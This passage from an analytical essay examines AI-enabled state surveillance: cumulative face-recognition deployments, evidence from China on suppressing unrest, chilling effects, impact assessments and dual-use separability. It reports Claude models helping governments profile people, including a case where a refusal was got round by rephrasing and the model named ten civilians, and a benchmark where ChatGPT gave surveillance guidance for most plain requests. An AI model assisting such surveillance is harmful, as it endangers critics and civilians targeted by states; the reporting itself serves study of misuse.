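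The most serious problem is that each deployment may be justified on its own even if all of them together would not be. The lower court in Bridges approved two deployments partly because each "was used for a limited time, and covered a limited footprint". London's police have since moved from vans to fixed cameras in Croydon, and SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported plans for more in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. The Home Office has paid to triple the number of vans in England and Wales. The purposes have also widened. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders, seven of whom they arrested. Home Office documents now describe using live facial recognition for immigration enforcement, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object*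 (2026). The commissioner expects face recognition to spread into existing camera networks, body-worn video and drones. When Carlo raised the prospect of a permanent network, the court dismissed it as speculation.

Some invented arithmetic shows how this goes wrong. Suppose that each camera brings a benefit of 10, and that the harm comes from linking sightings, so that every pair of cameras does a harm of 1 by revealing people's routes. With n cameras, the harm is n(n − 1) ÷ 2. A camera assessed alone does no harm, so every one passes. A hundred of them bring a benefit of 1,000 and a harm of 4,950. (This describes a network that stores everyone's movements, which the British cameras do not do at present.)

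Defenders can reply that this objection applies only to weighing done badly. An official who compared each new camera with the existing network would approve the eleventh, which adds a harm of 10, and refuse the twelfth, which adds 11. This gives the right answer, but only if each addition does more harm than the last. If the first 50 cameras have already frightened people away from protests, the fifty-first does almost no further harm and will easily be approved. Somebody then has to judge the whole programme, including the cameras already up. Parliament could do this in the promised law by limiting the total.

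The last difficulty is that the people who weigh the benefits and harms often stand to benefit themselves. A police officer authorises each deployment of face recognition in London, and the force reports its own results. Defenders answer that outsiders check the police. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software, the courts reviewed the policy, and the planned watchdog could seek an injunction against a force in extreme cases. But Holgate and Farbey said their court was not concerned with "the merits and demerits" of face recognition. They checked that the police had clear rules for weighing benefits and harms, but left that judgement to the police.

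A developer who estimates marginal risk may face no outside check. In the invented example, the company can sell its app if it estimates the government's chance without the app at 39%, but must give the app up if it estimates 37%. Defenders of the method reply that publishing the estimate lets others dispute it, which is more than most companies offer when they simply announce that a product is safe.

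## Whether surveillance tools make repression worse

To estimate marginal risk, a company has to guess how much more likely a government is to jail its critics once it has better surveillance software. The software may make hardly any difference, since governments jailed protest leaders long before face recognition existed. The size of the effect matters differently to each of the four views. The case for banning face identification because no institution can contain it depends on the software adding a great deal to what police could already do. People who would decide case by case need to know how much it adds, and where. Reformers can accept that it helps dictators, as long as good laws keep it in check elsewhere. If nobody knows how large the effect is, the decision depends on whether developers carry the burden of proof.

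### Unrest and face recognition in China

The best evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether Chinese officials buy face recognition to control protest, and whether it works. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports, and found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. To measure purchases, they searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them with a list of 7,837 face recognition firms, which gave them 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one, a city police department ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

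Security agencies bought more surveillance technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, the agencies' purchases of face recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity usually varies. Face recognition purchases had risen only slightly beforehand. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

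Officials' habit of buying this software where people protest makes it hard to tell whether it works. A simple comparison would show the most software in the places with the most unrest, even if the software were suppressing protest there. The researchers needed a cause of unrest that officials don't control, so they used the weather.

They gave a statistical program 18 weather variables, from rain to air pressure, and let it find the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The program could also take into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day, and this proved essential, because weather alone predicted little. The top predictor was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. The researchers called the resulting forecast "conducive weather". They then asked whether the same conducive weather produced less unrest in prefectures whose police already had more face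 recognition:

Unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × Weather + β₃ × (Weather × AI) + controls

AI is the number of face recognition contracts that local security agencies had signed by the previous quarter. β₂ measures how strongly unrest responds to weather that favors it where that number is average. If face recognition suppresses unrest, β₃ should be negative. The controls remove lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affect the whole country at once.

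The researchers ran the same calculation with other things in place of police AI, to see whether those would explain the result equally well.

| What the prefecture has more of | Effect of conducive weather at the average | Change with one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition | 0.92 | −0.23 |
| Police face recognition combined with cameras | 0.91 | −0.57 |
| Face recognition bought by other public bodies | 0.94 | −0.04 (could be chance) |
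| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.98 | −0.01 (could be chance) |

One standard deviation more police face recognition removes about 25% of the effect of weather conducive to unrest. Weather one standard deviation more conducive than usual is associated with roughly 17 extra events per quarter in a prefecture with average police AI, and 13 in a prefecture with one standard deviation more. A few very restless prefectures raise these figures; the average prefecture had only 2.4 events per quarter. Beraja and colleagues say that adding cameras to the software halves the effect, though their coefficients imply a somewhat larger reduction. Cameras without the software did not suppress unrest, which suggests that identifying people matters more than filming them.

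The third row of the table shows that AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks did not go with less unrest. It should have if the main result arose because competent, modern local governments both buy AI and give people less to protest about. The main result also barely changed when the researchers took account of how many police each prefecture had hired.

The estimate is imprecise. In two of the four versions of the calculation, it falls just short of statistical significance, and in the basic version the data are compatible with anything from no reduction to a reduction of about half. Officials could not control the weather, but they did choose how much face recognition to buy, and a prefecture that bought more may also have recruited informers or paid off angry workers. The researchers could check only some of these possibilities. They also did not count the protests prevented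 overall. In average weather, one standard deviation more police AI was associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, so the effect appears mainly when conditions already favour protest.

GDELT counts only events that reached the news, and police with better software might be better at keeping protests out of it. The researchers reply that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, and that Chinese censors have generally allowed news of local unrest. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40% of the security contracts in Xinjiang, the region best known for surveillance of a minority.

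The study's most important gap is that it measured unrest and not repression, with no figures for arrests, beatings or prison terms. Police who can pick out a few organisers might end a protest while hurting fewer people than police who clear a square with clubs. The study gives good evidence that face recognition helps the Chinese state keep people off the streets, but much less evidence about what happens to those people.

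### What security contracts do for the firms

Beraja and colleagues also followed the companies that won the contracts. They called a contract politically motivated if a security agency signed it in a prefecture where unrest in the previous quarter was above the median. Within two years of its first such contract, a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers. The firms had shown no unusual growth before the contract.

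Winning any government contract might help a company, so the researchers compared these firms with others that had won contracts from non-security bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The security contractors still produced about ten more products. When the analysis adjusted for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to four and could have been due to chance, although the difference held up in most other versions of the analysis. Contracts help firms partly by bringing in money, so adjusting for that money may remove part of the real effect. Security contractors were also three to four percentage points more likely to begin exporting, in an industry where few firms export.

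The researchers counted products without measuring their quality, and they did not follow the exports to see how foreign buyers used them. But the finding complicates the claim that surveillance software merely serves rulers who would repress anyway. Such a ruler could have sent more officers instead, but buying software pays for the next version, which other governments can then buy.

### Six systems compared

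China is one country with one ruling party, but Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems under very different governments. Using news investigations, audits, procurement notices and official statements, they followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state. They looked for features that enable authoritarian practices such as concentrating the means of coercion, weakening oversight and punishing people in advance. They expected these features to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern of that kind.

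| System | Where | What it does | Enabling features they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads car licence plates | Shared databases, vague reasons for searches, weak rules for private owners |
| Live facial recognition vans | Britain | Look for wanted people in crowds | Wide police discretion, inconsistent procedures |
| Smart Check | Netherlands | Screened welfare claims | Uneven errors by nationality |
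| Lavender | Israel | Recommended people in Gaza as military targets | Link to lethal force, cursory human checks |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Combines police data in Xinjiang | Data from many sources, classification by ethnicity |
| Sfera | Russia | Takes payment by face in the Moscow metro | Reuse by police, exemption from biometric law |

These cases share several features. Officials in the United States, Britain, China and Russia all connected their systems to other databases. Legal gaps helped police in Russia and the United States. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts police, and US federal agencies can get around state laws through informal sharing with private camera owners. Human checks failed in both Israel and the United States. Investigative reporters found that Israeli analysts spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender picked out, checking only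 that the target was male. American police have to record a reason when they search Flock's data, but the reason is often too vague to audit.

Sania and colleagues did a qualitative study of systems that fitted an existing classification of AI-enabled authoritarian systems and had enough public documentation in English. They looked for features that help authoritarians and left features that restrain them for future research. They were therefore likely to find enabling features in every case, and they cannot determine how common such features are or whether they cause repression. Some of their labels are also questionable. They classify Smart Check as encoding protected characteristics, although Amsterdam's developers had left nationality out of the model.

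The six systems differ far more in their outcomes than in their features. Amsterdam's officials ended their system after a trial. By 2022, Moscow police had detained 141 people whom Sfera had identified for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also reported that officers had arrested them ahead of big holidays, before anyone had planned to march. This suggests that the type of government greatly affects how officials use a system, even if it has less effect on how they build one.

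The comparison does support one part of the argument from weak institutions. Moscow introduced Sfera as a quicker way to pay the fare. A city with good intentions can connect the databases without closing the legal gaps, and a later government that wants to use the system for repression will have little left to build.

### Chilling effects

The harm includes chilling effects as well as arrests. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech, association or movement because someone may be watching, as Silkie Carlo did when she stayed away from protests in London. These effects are hard to measure because they consist of things people didn't do.

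*The chilling effects of surveillance and human rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with people in Uganda and Zimbabwe and finds that surveillance affected them in similar ways, including in their freedom of assembly. Much of the earlier discussion had relied on hypothetical cases or single experiences. *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with Zimbabweans whom the state had put under surveillance. It argues that the usual focus on privacy misses much of the harm, which also affects people who only believe that the state is watching them.

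The campaign group Unwanted Witness has collected cases from seven African countries in which governments used spyware and other tools to intimidate activists and journalists. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital spying, interviewed exiles and members of diaspora communities whom governments had threatened online. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) reports that the researchers found similar effects, including fear, isolation, self-censorship and withdrawal from campaigning.

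These interviews are good evidence that the effect exists, but poor evidence of its size. They concern surveillance in general, so they can't separate the effect of face recognition from that of phone tapping, informers or memories of being beaten. The most frightened people may also refuse to talk to researchers.

The Chinese figures have the opposite weakness. Beraja told MIT News, in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, that the technology "is effective in chilling unrest", but fewer protests could mean that people stayed at home out of fear or that police had already detained the organisers. The two kinds of evidence are consistent with each other, but neither supplies what the other lacks.

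If believing that a surveillance system works is enough to frighten people, the system doesn't have to work well to do this kind of harm. A government can announce that its cameras recognise everyone, and people who have no way of checking will act as if they do. Developers who test only accuracy will miss this harm, as will critics who assume that inaccurate software harms only the people it misidentifies.

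### Language models and the cost of watching people

Until recently, governments could intercept far more messages than they could read. Someone had to read them and decide which writers mattered, and few people had the necessary languages and training. A general-purpose language model can do much of that reading.

In September 2026 the American developer Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes misuse of its Claude models that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) recounts the surveillance cases. A Chinese operation that gathers intelligence on religious affairs had shrunk from "many teams of analysts" to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Claude also analysed social media posts for Chinese officials, rated the posts'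 political sensitivity and helped to pick people for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring. One state security bureau had written a manual on using AI for surveillance.

In Mali, a single consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to build a system that takes data from mobile phone operators and compiles dossiers on people.

The mechanism is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose that a security agency has $1 million a month and that investigating one person costs $1,000 in analysts' time. It can investigate 1,000 people, and it will choose organisers and journalists. If AI cuts the cost to $10, it can investigate 100,000, including people who went to one march or shared one joke. In general, an agency will investigate anyone for whom:

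value of watching the person > cost of watching the person

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Sabin that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. That is compatible with the invented example, because the agency still targets its critics, although it can now watch those who previously weren't worth an analyst's time.

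Statistical evidence from the older technology gives some support for the mechanism. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying face recognition, and that desk jobs made up a larger share of the new posts. A smaller staff may also remove a restraint on the government, because any of the hundreds of analysts it would otherwise need could refuse, leak documents or warn a friend.

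Tools that make it easier to investigate people don't make every other part of repression easier. An agency with enough officers to question 500 people a month will still question 500, however many dossiers it has, but it can choose them better and send an automatic warning to everyone else. The harm therefore grows less than the number of investigations does.

The recent reports contain more about monitoring than about censorship, although a program that rates posts for political sensitivity already does part of a censor's job. One operation planned to have many accounts report journalists at an exile news outlet for breaking a platform's rules, but there is no sign that it carried out the plan. A Chinese law that took effect in mid-2026 forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that only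 AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce a law this broad. This is a forecast, but it raises the serious possibility that governments will pass laws they would once have thought pointless because enforcing them took too much labour.

Anthropic drew all the cases in its report from its own records and chose them because they were notable, not typical. Its attributions to governments are sometimes uncertain. The Citizen Lab researchers, who analysed the report in October, point out that it doesn't show that any of the spying led to physical attacks, and it gives no count of people questioned or jailed. So there is strong evidence that AI cuts the cost of surveillance, but little evidence of what governments do with the savings. All the surveillance cases involved Claude models below Anthropic's most powerful class, so none of these governments needed the most capable AI. Claude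 sometimes refused to help. In one case it declined to write a surveillance report, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten civilians.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics point out that Nazi officials used IBM's machines to organise genocide decades before any police force had face recognition, and that other regimes have relied on card files and informers. Sania and colleagues agree that AI does not originate authoritarian practices. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks repression would disappear along with the software, but the dispute is over what AI adds, and it could still make existing practices worse.

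Sceptics have a stronger argument when they say that police, prisons and orders matter more than software. In Xinjiang, according to investigations that Sania and colleagues cite, advanced computer vision gathers the data, but simple rules determine who is detained. Officials could have applied similar rules on paper, and without the camps they would have had nowhere to send the people the cameras identified. British police also scan faces in the street, but nobody has shown that they round up past protesters before public holidays.

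Yet this suggests that the harm surveillance tools do depends on the institutions that use them. Software that does little harm under one government may do a lot under a more repressive one, which is also the government that most wants to buy it. In the Chinese study, police who already wanted to suppress protest got better tools, and the tools appear to have helped them do it. The role of institutions is therefore a reason to care who the customer is, but it should not much reassure a developer, who cannot choose that customer's successor.

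A third complaint is that these systems often work badly. Lavender reportedly misidentified about 10% of its targets, and the Xinjiang platform treated facial expressions and skin pores as signs of criminality. Bad software will struggle to find a careful organiser, but a government that wants to frighten a whole population can tolerate false positives, and the innocent people it detains by mistake are still imprisoned. In Gaza, the errors could be fatal. The complaint is also becoming less valid, since face identification is now very accurate and ordinary language models can already write usable dossiers.

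The objection that the evidence comes from one country is harder to answer. China has a large security budget, a domestic AI industry and a party that has ruled since 1949. The data on unrest stop in 2020, and the study covers only face recognition. Reports from Moscow show police using face recognition against protesters, but not how many they would have caught without it. A poorer government might use its software badly, as many governments do with expensive equipment. Mali's consultant suggests that money and expertise now matter less than they did, though nobody has measured whether Malians protest less as a result.

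The sceptics are therefore right that AI is seldom the reason a government represses people, and that nobody can say how much it adds to repression outside China, but they have not shown that it adds nothing. A company that sells face recognition to a police force that already hunts protesters cannot reasonably assume the sale adds no harm, even though it has no reliable way to estimate how much.

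## Whether the harm of a capability can be measured before it is built

Researchers have mostly studied the effects of surveillance systems that governments had already bought. A company still deciding whether to build one has no arrests to count, so it needs measures it can use before the system exists. Researchers have proposed hundreds of ways to measure whether an AI system is ethical, but very few would help with this decision.

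### What existing measures cover

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers that proposed ways to measure how well an AI system follows one of 11 ethical principles. They mainly searched two large databases of computing research for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023.

| Principle | Measures | Share of the 791 |
|---|---|---|
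| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% |
| Seven others, including dignity, autonomy and responsibility | 79 | 10.0% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because a few measures belong to more than one principle.)

Most of the measures examine the model or its output, and only a quarter look at how people interact with that output. The few that cover a whole system mostly measure its energy use or carbon emissions.

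A measurement can stop a project only if someone has said which result would be bad enough. Just 213 of the measures (27%) came with a stated criterion, and few of those papers discussed where to set the threshold. Most of the criteria concern equal treatment. For example, one rule of thumb is that a system should select members of a disadvantaged group at least 80% as often as members of the most advantaged group.

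The gap in measurement is widest for political and civic harms, which matter most in surveillance. Rismani and colleagues classed 205 measures as concerning harm to society as a whole, but all of these dealt with either the environment or people's ability to understand the system. A company could read all 257 papers they reviewed without finding a way to measure whether its software would keep people away from protests, or a level of harm at which to abandon the project. The researchers also found no case in which anyone had linked a measurement of one component to harm that users later experienced.

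The sample partly explains this. It covers computing research up to 2023, so it leaves out work by economists, such as the Chinese study of unrest. That study did measure a political effect, but only after the police had bought the software. The sample also leaves out written assessments that produce no number.

### Assessing a proposal

Several methods start from a proposed system and the people it would affect. The fullest is in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a voluntary guide to assessing what an AI system might do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A team using it would normally work through these steps:

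1. Describe the system's purpose, its data, the setting and the people it may affect.
2. Look for risk factors, such as a history of discrimination in that field or weak protection against unintended uses.
3. Judge each possible harm by its scale (how serious it is), its scope (how many people it affects and for how long), its reversibility and its probability.
4. Decide whether the system should go ahead at all, and how much further assessment it needs.
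5. If the risks are serious but the project continues, consult the people affected where appropriate, repeat the assessment in more depth, and plan how to avoid, reduce or compensate for the harm.

At the fourth step, the team answers the guide's "zero questions" about whether existing methods would solve the problem better, what marginal risk AI would add, and how someone might misuse the system. It can then decide not to build the system because the risks outweigh the benefits or because the use is incompatible with human rights. The second reason lets a team reject a search for peaceful critics without weighing risks against benefits, as a court can. The guide also tells teams to consider what a system would do in combination with similar ones. Officials neglect this when they approve surveillance cameras one at a time.

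HUDERIA's weakness is its lack of thresholds. The authorities or the project team choose how to combine the four judgements, and a project team usually wants its project to go ahead. The guide recommends including people from several disciplines and reflecting on whose views are missing, but it does not require an outsider to agree.

The EU has made a narrower assessment compulsory. Under the AI Act, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers will have to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before first using them. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, they must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, which groups it will affect and how it might harm them. They must also explain their plans for human oversight and for responding if the harm occurs, including how they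 will handle complaints. They then send a completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products sold in the EU.

The assessment comes too late to prevent anyone from building the system. The organisation doing it is usually a customer, and the article requires it to plan for harm but doesn't mention that a risk might be too great to take. A customer that records a grave risk may drop the purchase, and developers would notice if enough customers did so. But the people most likely to object have no right to take part in the assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, which explains the purpose of the assessment, says only that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups where appropriate.

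Lawmakers have also postponed the duty, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for these high-risk rules. The public can comment on a draft of the questionnaire until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

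Researchers who apply for EU funding may have to answer similar questions earlier, while still designing a project. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) provides one questionnaire for them and another for the ethics reviewers who examine their proposals. Its advice creates no new obligations, but it gives reviewers outside the project a part in the assessment.

Audits could also look beyond the software to the institution that uses it. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, start from ImpactPro, the health algorithm that predicted costs instead of need. Using a closer measure of medical need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs correctly would have missed this, so they propose adding a "power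 test" with four questions:

- Who defined the problem, what alternatives did they consider, and what would happen without AI?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts, and could the institution stop using the system?
- Who receives the benefits, and who bears the errors and extra costs?
- Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

Ragnedda and Ruiu want regulators to approve the auditors and make them disclose their financial ties. The auditors would record the answers, but elected lawmakers, courts and affected communities would still decide what to do about them. An honest auditor of System B, the software in the invented demonstration, would write that the government chose to target its critics and that they bear the harm. This is more revealing than a table of error rates. But no answer would make a system fail the audit, so the government could publish the audit and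 still go ahead with the system. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks already includes a decision on whether to go ahead, which the answers to their questions could inform.

A fourth method draws on past failures. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, studied 774 cases, of which 261 involved harm and the rest were common applications and industry case studies. They drew up seven grids from these cases, and a design team places its idea on the grids before building anything. On one grid, the team compares how well the model will probably perform with how well it must perform to be useful and safe. Red squares mark the largest gaps, and an idea that lands in one may not be feasible.

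The researchers apply their method to two systems from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The Family Screening Tool helps officials decide which families to investigate, so it needs excellent predictions, and the county's patchy records are unlikely to support them. Hello Baby predicts which newborns may later enter foster care, and the county offers their parents voluntary help. A wrong prediction usually leads only to an unnecessary offer, so moderate accuracy is enough. The contrast is sensible, but the researchers already knew about the criticism of the Family Screening Tool when they assessed it, so they showed that the method can explain a failure, which is easier than predicting one.

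The method has a more basic limitation for surveillance, because Saxena and colleagues left out deliberate misuse and looked for systems that would perform worse than their users need. System B performs very well, and each improvement in its accuracy would move it towards a safer square on the grids that concern performance.

| Method | What goes in | Who judges | What comes out | Can the result be "do not build"? |
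|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUDERIA | Purpose, setting, risk factors, people affected | The project team or the authorities | A judgement of each harm, a decision on whether to proceed, and a plan | Yes |
| EU fundamental rights assessment | Planned use, groups affected, risks, safeguards | The organisation that will use the system | A completed questionnaire | No, though the organisation may decide not to use it |
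| Power test | Objectives, alternatives, contracts, costs, means of appeal | An auditor | A record of who chose what and who bears the consequences | Only if someone else acts on the record |
| AI Mismatches | Expected performance, required performance, cost of errors | The design team | Positions on seven grids | Yes, if the system would perform too badly |

The two methods that can most easily end in a refusal both leave the judgement largely to the people who proposed the project.

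### What a language model will do for a repressor

These methods work best for systems with a specific purpose, which a general-purpose language model lacks. Researchers can instead give the model requests that a repressive official might make and count how many it fulfils.

Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, describes one such test, SocialHarmBench. It contains 585 requests across seven categories, including surveillance, and 34 countries, and software scores the answers. Its designers left out any request that might be innocent, so that a model which helps has clearly done something wrong. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but a lot of surveillance looks like ordinary office work, so a model that refused all 585 requests might still help an official merge two lists of names.

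Hussain's study found that ChatGPT gave substantive surveillance guidance for 33 of 55 plain requests. The model's safeguards therefore did not reliably prevent such guidance. The requests were not a representative sample, so the 60% rate is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT assists surveillance in general.

Such tests count answers, which are an indirect measure of harm. An official who could have found the same guidance in a manual gains little from the model, while one who saves a thousand hours of reading gains a great deal, yet the tests count each as one fulfilled request. Researchers could measure the harm more directly by asking two groups of investigators to find out as much as possible about consenting volunteers and letting only one group use the model. The difference in time and results would be an estimate of what the model adds.

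Developers need a working model before they can test its capabilities. The results can inform the decision to release that model or build a more capable successor, but not the decision to build the first one. A refusal during testing also does not show that the model lacks a capability, since a model may be able to write a dossier on a journalist and still decline.

### Assessing the demonstration

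A short assessment of System B shows how much of the harm a developer could count. In the invented demonstration, the police film 10,000 people to find 200 critics. The software finds 198 of them and wrongly flags about one other person.

Suppose also that the cameras and software cost $20,000 for the day, or $2 per person. An officer comparing faces by hand earns $40 an hour and needs half an hour for each demonstrator, so each check costs $20. The same $20,000 would pay for checking only 1,000 of the 10,000 people. If the officers choose those 1,000 at random and never make a mistake, they will find about 20 critics at $1,000 each, compared with about $101 each for System B.

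Suppose the police in a better-governed country use the same software on a crowd of the same size to look for 200 people wanted by independent courts for violent crimes.

| Indicator | Search for 200 critics | Search for 200 violent suspects | Count or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | 10,000 scanned, about 199 flagged | 10,000 scanned, about 199 flagged | Count |
| Cost per person watched | $2 instead of $20 | $2 instead of $20 | Count |
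| Means of contesting | Appeal to the police within 30 days | Hearing before a judge within 2 days | The days are a count; the fairness of the hearing is a judgement |
| Ease of withdrawal | 90 days' notice; police keep the names | 90 days' notice; police must delete the data | The notice is a count; whether officials will really give up the system is a judgement |
| Who gains power | The government, over its opponents | The police, over suspects, with courts supervising them | Judgement |

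The first two rows are identical, so a developer who relied on those counts could not tell which search is persecution and which is ordinary policing.

The counts are still useful. The fall from $20 to $2 means the police will be able to afford to check everyone in the crowd, which they could not before. About 9,801 people in each crowd are scanned without being flagged, and they may reasonably object even to a search for violent criminals. HUDERIA suggests that teams consider both slight effects on many people and grave effects on a few. An assessor following that advice would record the people scanned and the people flagged separately instead of averaging across them.

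The row on contesting is easy to fill in badly, because an assessor who checks only whether an appeal exists would credit the government with a safeguard that is useless to nearly everyone it punishes. The person whom System B wrongly flagged can appeal by proving who they are, but that doesn't help the 198 critics, whom the software identified correctly.

A developer also has to make this assessment before knowing which column applies. The software is the same in both, and the developer could reasonably estimate its accuracy and cost from laboratory tests and price lists, but nobody can know in advance who will be on the next government's list. In the last row, the developer can enter only that an unbuilt system will give power to whoever controls the list, and then has to judge who that is likely to be over the system's lifetime.

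### Objections to measuring

Many managers would want to turn such a table into one score. Suppose an assessor rates the search for critics on each row from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severe). The ratings are 2 for the people covered, 3 for the low cost, 2 for contesting, 1 for withdrawal and 4 for power. The company rejects any project that scores more than 65% of the maximum.

- All rows count equally: (2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 4) ÷ 20 = 60%, so the company builds it
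- Power counts double: (2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 8) ÷ 24 = 67%, so the company rejects it

The system and the ratings are the same in both calculations, so the company's decision depends on how much a government's power over its critics should matter compared with, say, a convenient notice period. That is a moral question, and someone who saw only "60%" would not know that the assessor had answered it.

Assessors can rate each right separately, so that good privacy protection doesn't cancel out a grave threat to free assembly. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the method for EU-funded research uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that a free tool from Catalonia's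 data protection authority also rates each affected right separately. Somebody still has to decide which rating is bad enough to stop a project.

A second objection is that assessments make bad projects look respectable. Ragnedda and Ruiu call one version of this "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and an auditor checks that the system meets the target. The public then sees the original choice with an auditor's approval, even if nobody meant to deceive anyone.

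There is some evidence that people write assessments to suit themselves. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required researchers to describe the possible harms of their work. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examines the statements in 35 papers. Some researchers used the statement to promote their work, "balanced" harms against unrelated benefits or left the responsibility to future users. One paper included the assurance that a failure of its method would "not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". The study gives examples but no counts, so it is unclear how common this was. Other researchers admitted that they could not predict the effects of their work.

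The harm of a capability is hard to predict before it is built. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote David Collingridge's 1982 remark about controlling technology: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. This is a serious problem for a really new capability. But police in Moscow have already used face identification to detain protesters, so a developer who proposes a better version has less excuse for not foreseeing that another government might do the same.

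An assessor may also depend on the builder or buyer for money. Amsterdam, for example, paid Deloitte for its work on Smart Check, which the firm approved. HUDERIA and the AI Act both let organisations assess themselves, which gives them an even more direct interest in the result. Payment doesn't prove an assessment is wrong, though. Google funded the review by Rismani and colleagues, and two of its five authors work for Google Research, yet its findings reflect poorly on the measures technology companies use.

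Defenders of measurement reply that people who don't measure still make a judgement, and that theirs is harder to contest. In the example above, an opponent can see from the assessor's ratings that power counts for only a fifth of the total, and can argue that it should count for more. If an executive had simply judged the project acceptable, the opponent would have had nothing so specific to dispute. Similarly, journalists in Amsterdam could show bias in both Smart Check and the caseworkers' decisions only because the city had tested them.

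This is a good reply to anyone who would replace a flawed assessment with an executive's instinct, but it is less persuasive against people who would ban System B outright, since their judgement is also public and open to argument. The reply also works only if organisations publish their assessments. Ragnedda and Ruiu would let companies keep real trade secrets in a confidential annex, but would still require a useful public summary. Even a published assessment protects people only if they can safely criticise it. In the invented demonstration, the 200 critics have the best reason to criticise the assessment, but they were put on the list for speaking up.

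## Whether a harmful capability can be separated from a useful one

A developer who decides against building a system like System B still has to work out what else to give up. If engineers can remove the harmful capability and keep the rest, the developer gives up little else. If they can't, the developer also gives up using the system to search for missing children, and those children's parents will have a fair complaint.

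Most of the disputed capabilities are dual use, meaning that they have both valuable and harmful applications. People who would regulate uses tend to assume that nobody can split such a capability, while those who would refuse to build it often hope that somebody can. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let U be the value of the useful capability and H the harm from the harmful one. Suppose that engineers have a method that removes a share r of the harm but also destroys a share q of the benefit. What remains is worth:

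(1 − q) × U − (1 − r) × H

With invented values of 100 for U and 150 for H, the results are:

| | Harm removed (r) | Benefit lost (q) | Value of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything | 0% | 0% | 100 − 150 = −50 |
| Poor separation | 10% | 2% | 98 − 135 = −37 |
| Good separation | 90% | 5% | 95 − 15 = 80 |
| Build nothing | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A developer should build the system if the harmful capability can be separated well from the useful one, and otherwise should build nothing. Someone who thinks the harmful capability is wrong whatever its benefits will reject weighing the benefits against the harms, but will still want to know whether nearly all of the harmful capability can be removed.

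### How much vision research is surveillance research

Face identification came out of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. Researchers could try to separate out the harmful part by refusing to work on surveillance while continuing their other work. How much they would give up depends on how much of the field is surveillance research, and estimates from two studies are very different.

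Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, studied more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. *Nature* published the final version in 2025. The researchers also read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely. In that sample, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. The 2023 version sorts the documents by the most specific kind of data they target:

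| Data extracted | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, especially faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
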